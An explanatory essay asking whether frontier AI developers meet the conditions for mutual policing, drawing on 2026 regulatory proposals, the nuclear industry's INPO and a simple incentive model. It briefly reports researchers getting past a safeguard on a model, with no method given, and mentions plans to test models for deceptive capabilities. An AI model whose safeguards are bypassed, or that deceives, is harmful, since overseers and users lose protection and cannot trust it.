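# Shared Fate and Industry Self-Regulation: Do Frontier AI Developers Meet the Conditions?

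## What does the shared-fate argument claim, and why is it being put to AI developers?

In industry self-regulation, firms write, monitor or enforce their own industry's rules instead of leaving that work to the state. Thomas notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that the US Congress has created versions of it for stockbroking, futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing. Its obvious weakness is what economists call free-riding. A firm that pays for inspectors is paying people to look for its own faults, and it would do better to save the money while its competitors took all the precautions.

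The shared-fate argument gives a reason firms might resist that temptation. If an accident at one firm damages every firm in the industry, each has a selfish motive to watch the others, and competitors may end up policing one another. In 2026 executives and US officials proposed several schemes for an industry watchdog over frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability available (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google). Some of those schemes would work only if the shared-fate argument holds for frontier developers, and the AI industry may not meet the argument's conditions.

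### Three arrangements with one name

People use "self-regulation" for arrangements that have little in common beyond the absence of an ordinary government regulator.

The loosest is a company's own policy, where the company writes the rules, judges whether it has kept them, and can rewrite them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defends this version. He rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Anthropic's promise in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access also belongs here. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it as a unilateral step, so Anthropic alone decides whether to keep it.

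A voluntary industry body goes further. Several firms pay for a common organisation and agree on standards, but a member that dislikes the standards can leave. The existing example in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a safety association that includes most large Western frontier developers. In July 2026 TechCentral described Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier lab outside it. The Forum has no legal power over its members, and no government agency backs it.

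The strictest version is the supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for an industry while a government agency oversees it. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices securities brokers in the United States under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas, who proposed an SRO for AI in April 2026, lists its key features as mandatory membership, industry funding, and a supervisor that can direct or veto its actions. FINRA's rules have the force of law for brokers, and a firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. FINRA can draft rules, but the SEC has to approve them, as the law professor Andrew Tuch told Le360 (2026). By Thomas's account, the SEC can also add to the rules or strike them out.

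Even with compulsory membership and a federal agency above it, FINRA has a mixed reputation. Kahn (2026) collects the complaints in *A FINRA for AI?*. Brad Bennett, who once ran FINRA's enforcement, has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms and so is not a neutral party, found that FINRA did not label any high-risk firms "restricted" in the first year it had the power to, although at least 13 qualified by SLCG's count. Enforcement would presumably be harder for a body with voluntary membership and no federal agency above it.

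In practice, the arrangements differ in what happens to a firm that refuses to follow a rule. A firm can edit its own policy or resign from a voluntary association. A broker that refuses to follow FINRA's rules can be expelled, and it then loses its business.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the shared-fate argument runs like this:

1. An accident at one firm harms every firm in the industry.
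2. The firms are numerous.
3. The technology is stable enough for lasting rules.
4. Therefore the firms will fund an enforcer and obey it.

The reason for premise 1 is that outsiders can rarely tell a careful firm from a careless one. After an accident, customers, voters and legislators turn against the product, and the careful firm suffers along with the rest. The damage to competitors is called the spillover. The premise comes from the American nuclear industry, where plant owners acted on it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

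Premise 1 is mostly a background assumption in the AI debate. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, came close to stating it when he called for an industry that avoids "any one model drop that breaks the world" (quoted by TechCentral), but he meant harm to everyone rather than to Microsoft's peers. The events of June 2026 are better evidence. Researchers at Amazon got past a safeguard on Anthropic's new model Fable 5, and the Commerce Department responded with export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic, which disputed how serious the flaw was, had to switch both models off worldwide and restored access only two weeks later. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, which made significant changes to its next model, Sol, before release. Trouble at one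 company may therefore have spread to another, though through officials rather than customers, and this is only one episode.

Premise 2 is harder to trace to anyone who states it outright. It seems to be inferred from the cases people cite, above all FINRA with its large membership of brokers. The argument for it would be that in a crowded industry no single member can bend the rules to suit itself or cut off the body's funding, and the others can expel a member without shutting the industry down. Thomas's design partly reflects the same worry. He wants developers to elect their board representatives instead of holding one seat each, because elected governors make it harder for any one firm to push rules that favour it, and he wants the membership threshold to include startups. But he does not treat a large membership as a condition of success. His proposed threshold is a model trained with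 at least 10^26 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic done in training), and he says that only a handful of models meet it.

Critics of an AI body also focus on its size, and they worry that it would be too small. Le360 reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told CNBC that a small group of AI companies should not define the rules for everyone, and that David Sacks, an influential adviser to President Trump, has raised the prospect of an AI cartel. They object that a few firms would cooperate too well, at the expense of competitors and customers. Premise 2 addresses a different failure, and a small group may find it easier to monitor its members.

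Premise 3 also has no identifiable author and is an inference from how industry bodies work. Such a body has to negotiate a standard, train people to inspect against it and build up a record of cases. This work is worthwhile only if the thing being regulated stays recognisable in the meantime. Nuclear reactors easily meet that condition because they run for decades.

Thomas argues nearly the opposite. He says Congress turns to SROs where technology is too complex and changes too quickly for a federal bureaucracy to handle, so a fast-moving industry is the right place for one. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Thomas is comparing an SRO with a government agency, and an SRO could be faster than an agency but still too slow for the technology. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations piece by three specialists, comes closest to stating the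 stability worry. It points out that tests lose their value as models reach top scores, and that a certificate issued on one day fails for systems that change between measurements. It treats this as a problem for the designers of a regulatory body to solve, not a reason for delay.

The premises also support the conclusion less securely than the numbered list makes it seem. Shared damage gives a firm a reason to want its competitors to be careful, but not by itself a reason to be careful itself or to pay for the inspectors. Thomas argues that members also have a motive to enforce the rules because they want their rivals scrutinized. Any particular rule costs some developers more than others to follow, so some firm will always gain from seeing it enforced. This is plausible, but the motive has nothing to do with accidents. It would exist in an industry with no shared fate, and it could equally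 well lead firms to press for rules that hurt a rival without making anybody safer. Thomas doesn't rely on this motive alone, and would also put the SRO under a statutory duty to enforce and let the supervisor step in directly if it failed to.

The argument also assumes, without saying so, that cutting corners brings no decisive prize. A power company that skimped on safety in 1979 could save some money, but it could not use the saving to take over the whole electricity market. If the AI race is winner-take-all, so that the first developer to pull ahead gets most of the reward, a firm might knowingly accept its share of an industry-wide scandal in order to win. Sada El-Balad's *أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك" تدعوان إلى وضع ضوابط لتطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report on statements by OpenAI and Anthropic, says that OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked for shared safety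 standards so that progress can continue without penalising companies that take a more cautious approach. Their request suggests that caution puts a company at a disadvantage. The whole argument may depend on how large that disadvantage is and whether the prize is really decisive.

### The proposals of 2026

Washington's attempts at oversight had been erratic before the industry proposed a plan. According to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*, after a last-minute call from Sacks in May, Trump scrapped an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. The Fable 5 shutdown followed in June. The stated reason for an industry body was predictability more than fear of what a competitor's accident might do.

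In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance, and Google's adopted FINRA's structure under the name "FARO". Frontier developers would join the body, and a federal supervisor would oversee it. Google also wants the rules to cover foreign models, and in the long run it favours each country testing its own firms' models and recognising other countries' approvals. The proposal is weakest on sanctions. Thomas finds rough agreement among the supervised proposals that a model should have to meet the body's standards before deployment, but he finds no account of who checks compliance or what happens to a developer that breaks a rule. He also argues that a full version needs an act of Congress. By September, Google was working on a body with no federal supervisor.

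On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA. The frontier labs would pay for it, and it would be run by a board with a majority of independent technical experts and representatives of industry, government and the open-source community. It would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. At first, labs would share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would face no sanction for declining. Hassabis hopes prestige will encourage them to take part, since a lab that undergoes testing would count as a frontier lab. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market, wherever it was developed. The body could also slow the industry down if necessary, as Constantin reports in *Hassabis wants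 a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026).

Nadella and Altman welcomed the plan, Musk called it a good starting point, and even Sacks, who has generally opposed AI regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Others criticised the voluntary phase. Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning pioneer, asked for a precise timetable for making the tests mandatory. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, said that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He argued that the international banking bodies cited as models worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. Amodei had already argued in June for a stronger body, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis wanted his organisation running before the end of 2026, but no such body seems to have opened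 by early December.

A July plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop would create an independent AI regulator that reports to the SEC, as FINRA does, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. The plan would give AI companies and Wall Street, which worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks, a larger part in setting safety standards. It left open which tests the regulator would run, who would fund it and what the SEC would do, and the report named no sanction. A draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organization then circulated inside the administration but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

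By mid-September, Bessent himself was making a different argument. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he told a House committee the labs wanted an exemption from liability and should not get one, and that he warned against letting large labs capture their regulator. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies hold certain safety conversations. That is different from a waiver of liability for harm, and it may be hard to do without. Le360 explains that even an industry body created entirely on the industry's own initiative needs a law, partly because competitors who agree on rules together risk a charge of collusion.

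**The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (September).** The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing a joint standards body before Amodei called on 12 September for AI companies to coordinate. OpenAI confirmed the work publicly on 15 September, in a statement that appears in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The White House had told them to find an industry consensus before it became involved.

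Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* (2026), which draws on the same report, gives the most detailed list of the planned body's tasks. The body would support outside organisations that test models before deployment, set guidelines for reporting safety incidents and qualifications for auditors, and define how the labs' voluntary commitments should work in practice. Its founders disagreed about whether it should test models itself. Some thought the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, lacked the resources to test models thoroughly.

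Only the three founders are committed, and Zuckerberg's opposition makes Meta unlikely to join early. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body's enforcement powers remain undefined. By early December there was no reliable sign of a launch.

Of all the 2026 schemes, this one depends most heavily on the shared-fate argument. FINRA's members obey it partly because the law requires them to, and a supervised AI body could function to some extent even if its members didn't care about one another's accidents. The planned authority copies FINRA but has no equivalent of the SEC, so the other members' own stake in the matter has to be enough for it to discipline a member.

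On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it a four-point plan for independent audits and robust internal controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Meta's signature is less surprising because the Accord doesn't create an industry body. Each company sets up its own controls and no member inspects another, so the Accord amounts to six company policies with a common outline. The strongest term for what a company owes if it falls short is "morally binding".

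The Accord does set deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date. None of the deadlines had arrived when the White House announced them, so there is no record yet of whether companies meet them. Each company also hires its own auditor and reports to its own board, which is quite different from the shared-fate argument's description of rivals watching each other.

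Legislation looks unlikely to come from the administration soon. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, his Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force with 120 days to review AI risks and existing law. Clayton knows the FINRA model because he once chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports his view that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with the harms. Amodei disagrees, and on 30 November he and OpenAI's leaders separately renewed their calls for tighter rules, as Grande reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (2026). Anthropic had signed the Accord two months earlier, but according to Sada El-Balad, Amodei wrote that the voluntary steps from late September were not enough and that only a legal requirement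 would make every company comply.

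## How did nuclear plant owners come to police one another?

All the owners of American nuclear plants joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required them to. Within nine years, INPO had helped push out the two top executives of a large utility. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) was the first in-depth account of how the owners came to police one another. Rees calls the arrangement "communitarian regulation". He attributes it to an "industrial morality", a shared idea of how a responsible operator behaves, and to "communal pressure" on operators who fall short.

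### What the accident cost owners who had not had one

On 28 March 1979 the core of Unit 2 at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partially melted. American reactors had by then run for a combined total of about 400 years without a major event. Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, said in the talk *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that 100 plants were cancelled in the aftermath and that 32 years passed without a new licence. Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, counts 97 cancellations among the 237 plants that utilities ordered between 1965 and 1978, with billions of dollars of capital lost, in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*.

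These figures probably overstate the spillover. Ellis's count of orders stops in 1978, the year before the accident, so demand for new plants may already have been falling. Neither man tries to separate the effect of the accident from other causes. Still, a careful owner had good reason to worry. Nobody can build or run a reactor without federal permission, and a clean record would not protect an owner if the public and Congress turned against reactors in general.

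Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the owners had little to do with one another. The officials Rees interviewed described each utility as an "island unto itself" or an "independent barony". He argues that the owners came together because the unsafe utilities among them threatened them all. So the accident largely created the close-knit group of owners that later made INPO work.

The government also pushed for an industry body. President Carter's commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, recommended strict standards from a new federal regulator and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence." Two months later, in December 1979, the industry created INPO. It is hard to know which the owners feared more, another accident or what Washington would do if they refused. Ellis gives much of the credit to one strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and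 to an ultimatum that made membership mandatory.

### From inspection to sanction

*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) gives the fullest short description of INPO's methods. The commission investigated the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill and wanted a similar body for offshore drilling. It describes INPO as it worked around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

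INPO inspects each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. The work takes five or six weeks, two of them at the plant. The team judges the plant against written performance objectives, but INPO discourages box-ticking and doesn't write its reports as checklists. The inspectors watch control-room crews in simulator exercises and look at maintenance, engineering, training and the way the plant corrects its own mistakes. The visiting staff also take what they learn back to their own utilities. Members pay according to the number of reactors they own, and INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million. INPO matches industry salaries, which a government agency usually can't do, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

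After the inspection, INPO gives the site a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Around 2010, about 40 percent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. INPO had last given a 5 in the late 1980s.

INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it reveals them to the people whose opinion an executive is likely to care about most. Once a year, usually in November, its president reads out every site's grade to the 26 chief executives in a private room. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it there and then. The others run similar plants and can tell a good explanation from a bad one. They also have a reason to help, and sometimes offer to lend staff. At the dinner afterwards, with a wider audience, INPO names only the plants that earned a 1.

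If a chief executive doesn't respond, INPO can go to the company's board of directors. It has little formal power of its own, but it can bring in two organisations that have such power.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is an insurer that the plant owners own jointly. It covers an owner's losses on its own site, such as property damage, decontamination and interrupted power, while a federal law limits what owners owe to everyone else. NEIL's staff can visit INPO's office to see the grades, and sites with good grades pay lower premiums. NEIL also requires its members to belong to INPO. An owner that left would have to notify NEIL and show that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and in practice NEIL's board would soon discuss ending its cover. By 2011 no owner had tried to leave. This greatly reduces the free-riding problem, because an owner that tried to save money on inspectors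 would risk losing its insurance.

The other is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO formally meets with the NRC four times a year to discuss trends. INPO keeps its grades confidential, but it notifies the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant, and the NRC can shut the plant down.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

INPO's best-known use of its full range of pressure was at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran and owned jointly with three other utilities. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a detailed history of the case in a letter to Philadelphia Electric's board. John Austin, the company's president, then had to forward the letter to the NRC, and it is now a public document (Austin, 1988).

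In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found performance declining at Peach Bottom and told the chief executive, James Everett, and the chief operating officer. INPO returned a year later, earlier than usual, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low". Management was defensive at the meeting to discuss the results, and Pate wrote a special letter about that and later met the two executives privately in Philadelphia. INPO inspected again in October 1986, found some improvement, and raised the grade to 4.

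Five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency had learned that month that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room, and it concluded that plant managers at every level knew or should have known. According to Pate's letter, the information came from six General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make the control room more professional. They went to the NRC after they complained to management and nothing changed.

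The documents from the time don't really support the oil spill commission's statement that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. INPO had seen for more than two years that the plant was badly run, but its inspectors had just raised the grade, and outsiders with no role in INPO reported the sleeping operators. The company was starting up a reactor at Peach Bottom two months after INPO delivered its 5, so a 5 can't have triggered a shutdown in 1986, although the commission describes it as doing so. The NRC was slow too. One of its inspectors had seen an operator apparently asleep in June 1985, and the agency had penalised the company several times without changing much.

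INPO's influence is much clearer after the shutdown. At Everett's request, it formed a panel of five industry figures to advise on the recovery. The company sent the NRC a recovery plan in August 1987 without reviewing it properly with the panel, and its managers maintained that the problems were at the plant rather than head office. On 28 August, Pate told a special committee of the company's board that senior management's approach had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. The NRC also rejected the company's explanation, and in October it put off reviewing the plan until the company revised it. INPO's next inspection again gave a rating of 5. When INPO's team presented its findings, Everett asked, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

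In December INPO asked to see the company's internal investigation. The chief operating officer resisted but gave in after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to know the facts. INPO's representative found about seven inches of interview records and no written analysis. Interviewees had described one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and another when only one person was there with the reactors at power.

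Pate sent his letter to the board committee on 11 January 1988. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", one of the plainest statements of shared fate in the affair. He also pointed out that shift supervisors, operators and the plant manager had lost their jobs or faced other measures, while nobody at head office seemed to have been held accountable. He supplied copies for every director and asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the NRC's chairman and the plant's three co-owners, all INPO members.

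Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, saying that it raised no new substantive issues and that top management accepted full responsibility. He resigned on 3 February, according to a chronology that the local campaign group TMIA compiled from newspapers and company reports. On 7 March the NRC noted in *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) that the company had elected a new president, who would also become chairman and chief executive when Everett retired in April. The company's new head of nuclear operations was already there on loan from Public Service Electric and Gas, one of the co-owners.

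TMIA attributes both departures to INPO's criticism. The timing fits, but by then Philadelphia Electric was also paying heavily for a closed plant. According to TMIA, a company spokesman eventually put the cost of the shutdown at $300 million. State regulators had also ordered the company to cut its rates by $37 million a year until Peach Bottom restarted. Losing the right to operate the plant therefore cost the company far more than the NRC's $1.25 million fine, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported as the largest in the agency's history.

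INPO's contribution was probably to focus the pressure on the company's directors. The NRC kept the reactors shut down, but the company was using that time to discipline operators and rearrange its managers. Pate told the directors that the fault was at the top and gave them a document that their insurer, partners and regulator would all read. NRC staff later wrote that the company produced a full response only after "considerable prodding" by the NRC and other outside organisations. The NRC accepted the revised plan in October 1988 and approved a restart in April 1989.

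The co-owners also had a more direct interest than other INPO members. They lost money while Peach Bottom was closed, and in July 1988 all three sued Philadelphia Electric. Some of the peer pressure in this case therefore came from contractual partners, and other industries may have no equivalent.

### Did INPO make the plants safer?

Reactor performance improved a great deal. *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (World Nuclear News, 2010) reports the usual figures, which Ellis gave to the oil spill commission. A typical American reactor produced about 63 percent of its maximum possible output over a year in the 1980s and about 91 percent by 2010. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to none at the average reactor, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. Median availability stayed at 91 or 92 percent from 2007 to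 2014, according to Ellis's later figures.

INPO's contribution to this is much harder to determine. The NRC regulated the same plants throughout, and the Kemeny commission had called for stricter federal standards when it called for an industry body. Operators were also gaining experience with reactors that had been new in the 1970s. A reactor that runs without interruption earns more, so owners had a commercial reason to improve two of the three measures even if nobody had graded them. Because every American owner belonged to INPO, there is no group of similar plants outside it for comparison.

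The figures also measure routine operation, which is different from protection against a rare disaster. A plant can run smoothly for years with a weakness in a system that it never needs. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* (1999) found that the NRC had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that plant operators claimed to have made. The group is a critic of the industry, and the unverified improvements may be sound, but the finding concerns a kind of safety that output figures don't measure.

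Secrecy makes INPO hard to judge from outside. According to the oil spill commission, the Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants with too little rigour and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Outsiders don't have INPO's grades, so they can't test these criticisms by comparing the grades with what later happened at each plant. Even the governor of Pennsylvania had to order Philadelphia Electric and INPO to release files on Peach Bottom in 1988, after failing for months to persuade the company to share the information.

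The oil spill commission concluded that INPO "does appear to have helped", which seems about right. Peach Bottom is good evidence that INPO could change a company's behaviour once the NRC had closed its plant. It is weaker evidence that INPO could do so alone, since more than two years of warnings before the shutdown had achieved little.

### What else the nuclear owners had in common

INPO benefited from limited competition as well as shared fate. Most utilities served their own region, so they had little chance of taking one another's customers. They could let another utility's engineers into the control room for two weeks because, as Ellis puts it, the industry had no secrets or intellectual property to protect.

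State commissions also regulated prices. A utility could ask them to let it recover its costs from customers, so spending on safety didn't necessarily leave it worse off than a cheaper competitor. Recovering costs this way can weaken the incentive to avoid accidents, however, if customers pay for the consequences. Commissions could also punish utilities, as Pennsylvania's did when it cut Philadelphia Electric's rates. According to TMIA, the company agreed in 1989 not to charge customers for $24.3 million of its shutdown costs but still sought $107 million from them through a rate increase.

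The technology also helped. The oil spill commission says that the industry used a few known designs at a limited number of fixed sites, and Ellis goes further, calling the technology "essentially identical". A lesson from one plant therefore applied at many others and stayed relevant for a long time. Peach Bottom's units received their licences in 1973 and 1974, and Pate could give the company a table of problems that INPO had found there repeatedly from 1984 to 1987. Inspectors can only make such comparisons if the plant stays largely the same between visits.

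There were also few owners. Premise 2 of the shared-fate argument requires numerous firms, but INPO's 26 members fitted into one room, which its annual meeting depends on. The nuclear case gives little support to the idea that many firms are necessary, although 26 is enough that the others can carry on if one is disgraced.

Writers on INPO disagree about which of these features are essential. Rees emphasizes the mutual threat, the shared morality and the pressure from peers. He describes the industry as fragmented until the accident, which implies that an industry doesn't have to be close-knit beforehand. The oil spill commission considers a regulator essential, because self-policing can supplement government oversight but never replace it. It treats uniform technology and a small number of sites as advantages that another industry could do without if it designed its self-regulatory body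 differently. Ellis is more pessimistic. In a talk on why INPO's success can't be replicated, his reasons include the single transforming accident, the weak competition, the common technology and the absence of trade secrets. He also says that self-regulation is "not sufficient", even in the nuclear industry.

All of them reason mainly from one success in which every favourable condition was present, so it can't show which conditions INPO could have managed without. The inference about the regulator is probably the strongest, because Peach Bottom allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In 1986 INPO had the grades, the peer pressure and the link to NEIL, but Everett stayed. He left after the NRC had closed the plant and rejected his recovery plan.

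Two of the conditions may now be weakening, which could leave INPO inspecting less uniform plants with a less demanding NRC behind it. In NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), the transcript of a public discussion in March 2026, a senior NRC official said that the agency was considering ambitious changes to its oversight because the industry had performed so well for so long. The NRC's chairman gave INPO part of the credit. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026), the Center on Global Energy Policy's summary of a February 2026 meeting, reports that participants worried that recent developments had challenged the NRC's independence, and suggested that INPO could speak up publicly for a strong regulator. The industry also expects reactors of many sizes and designs, including very small ones, to join the existing fleet.

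## When does a firm gain from rules that bind it and its rivals?

A simple model lets us change the conditions behind INPO's success one at a time, which we can't do with the nuclear case. The model below is illustrative, and its round numbers are not estimates for any real industry.

### The model

An industry has n firms of equal size. Each firm decides every year whether to take care, which costs c and lowers its yearly risk of a serious accident from p to q. An accident costs the firm D in damages, repairs and lost sales. It also costs each rival s·D, where s measures the spillover. If s is 0.1, each rival loses a tenth of what the firm loses. If s is negative, rivals gain, perhaps because frightened customers switch to them. A firm that does not take care while its rivals do gains g from them, through lower prices or an earlier launch.

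Suppose that nobody enforces anything. Taking care saves a firm (p − q)·D in expected accident losses, but the firm pays c and gives up g. So it takes care only if

(p − q)·D > c + g

The spillover s doesn't appear in this condition because it is a loss to the firm's rivals, and the firm gains nothing by preventing it. Shared fate therefore makes a firm want its rivals to be careful but doesn't make the firm itself more careful.

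Now suppose that an enforcer makes every firm take care. Each firm still pays c, but g disappears, because nobody can get ahead by cutting corners. The firm's own risk falls as before. The risk at each of the other n − 1 firms falls by the same amount, and each of their accidents would have cost it s·D. Enforcement leaves each firm better off if

(p − q)·D·[1 + (n − 1)·s] > c

Let care lower the yearly risk by 2 percentage points (p − q = 0.02), let an accident cost $10 billion, and let care cost $500 million a year. A firm on its own would be spending $500 million to avoid $200 million in expected losses, so it won't take care even if g is zero. What it gains from enforcement on everyone depends on n and s:

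| Firms (n) | Spillover (s) | Yearly benefit to each firm | After paying $500 million for care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | $2.18 billion | $1.68 billion better off |
| 5 | 0.1 | $280 million | $220 million worse off |
| 5 | 0.5 | $600 million | $100 million better off |
| 5 | −0.1 | $120 million | $380 million worse off |

In the industry of 100 firms, the firm's own precautions account for only $200 million of the $2.18 billion. The rest comes from fewer accidents at its 99 rivals. With five firms and the same spillover, the four rivals' precautions are worth only $80 million. A spillover of 0.5 makes the rules slightly worthwhile again. With a negative spillover, the firm loses $80 million a year when its rivals become safer, because it used to gain customers from their accidents.

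This is the best case for premise 2 of the shared-fate argument, that the firms must be numerous. But n and s matter only through the product (n − 1)·s, the combined loss of all the rivals as a multiple of D. With these figures, the product must exceed 1.5, which requires s above 0.375 for five firms and above 0.06 for an industry with INPO's 26 members. A small industry can therefore have enough shared fate if outsiders associate its members closely with one another.

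The figure for 100 firms also overstates the benefit. It keeps s at 0.1 however many firms there are, so one accident destroys $109 billion of value in the large industry and $14 billion in the small one. If the rivals' combined loss were $4 billion in both, each firm's benefit would be $280 million regardless of the number of firms. And if care can lower each firm's yearly risk by 2 percentage points, 100 careless firms must have at least two such accidents a year on average, which few industries would survive for long. Large numbers probably help most when the punishment hits every firm in full regardless of how many there are, as a moratorium on new licences would.

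Firms can also want binding rules without any shared fate. If care cost only $150 million, it would pay for itself, but a competitive gain (g) of $100 million would still tempt each firm to cut corners. Enforcement would make every firm $50 million a year better off even with s at zero, because the competitive gains cancel out when every firm cuts corners. OpenAI's founders asked for shared standards that don't penalise cautious companies, and their request fits this case at least as well as it fits shared fate. How large g is for AI developers, and whether finishing first makes it overwhelming, is a separate question.

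### Why a firm that wants the rules may still break them

A firm that gains when everyone obeys the rules gains even more if it cheats while the others obey. Cheating saves it $500 million a year, adds $200 million in expected losses and wins it g, for a net gain of $300 million plus g. To deter it, the enforcer must threaten an expected penalty larger than that. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the fine has to exceed $1.2 billion even when g is zero, and every extra $100 million of g raises that minimum by $400 million. If FINRA's former head of enforcement is right about its fines, they are too small to deter cheating.

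Someone also has to enforce the rules, and firms can free-ride on enforcement too. In the industry of 100, one cheat costs its rivals $1.98 billion a year in expected losses, but only $20 million each. They would all like the cheat punished, but each would prefer the others to bear the expense and the unpleasantness.

The model allows a partial agreement. If 17 of the 100 firms bound only themselves, each would gain $520 million at a cost of $500 million, even if the other 83 did nothing. They would lose some business to those 83, so the real margin would be smaller or negative. With five firms and a spillover of 0.5, four members would only break even, and one refusal could make the agreement fail.

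*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports some evidence from the American chemical industry that a critical number of firms may keep a programme going even though each would do better to free-ride. Lenox also describes two problems that can't arise among the model's identical firms. The first is adverse selection. Membership can reassure outsiders and help a company show in court that it was diligent, so a company with a poor record has a reason to join for that protection. The second is a form of moral hazard, because a protected member has less reason to spend money on improvement. Lenox thinks a programme needs explicit penalties to avoid both problems. But antitrust law limits the fines and boycotts that competitors can impose on one another, and a member of a voluntary programme can escape punishment by leaving.

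### Costs, unequal firms and firms that cannot pay

The model leaves out the cost of inspection. This may matter little if the only cost is the inspectors' pay, since INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million came to less than $4 million per member. Letting competitors' staff see how a firm works could do more harm. INPO's members had few trade secrets to lose, but a company whose main asset is its know-how might consider this a serious drawback.

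Real firms also differ, so a rule that suits the average firm may not suit all of them. With five firms and a spillover of 0.5, a firm that already takes care for its own reasons pays nothing extra under the rules and gains $400 million from its rivals' new caution, so it will campaign for the rules. A firm for which care costs $700 million ends up $100 million worse off and will probably stay out or press for weaker rules. Spillovers can differ too, since a company with a reputation for safety might gain customers after a rival's accident while a less trusted one suffers along with the rival.

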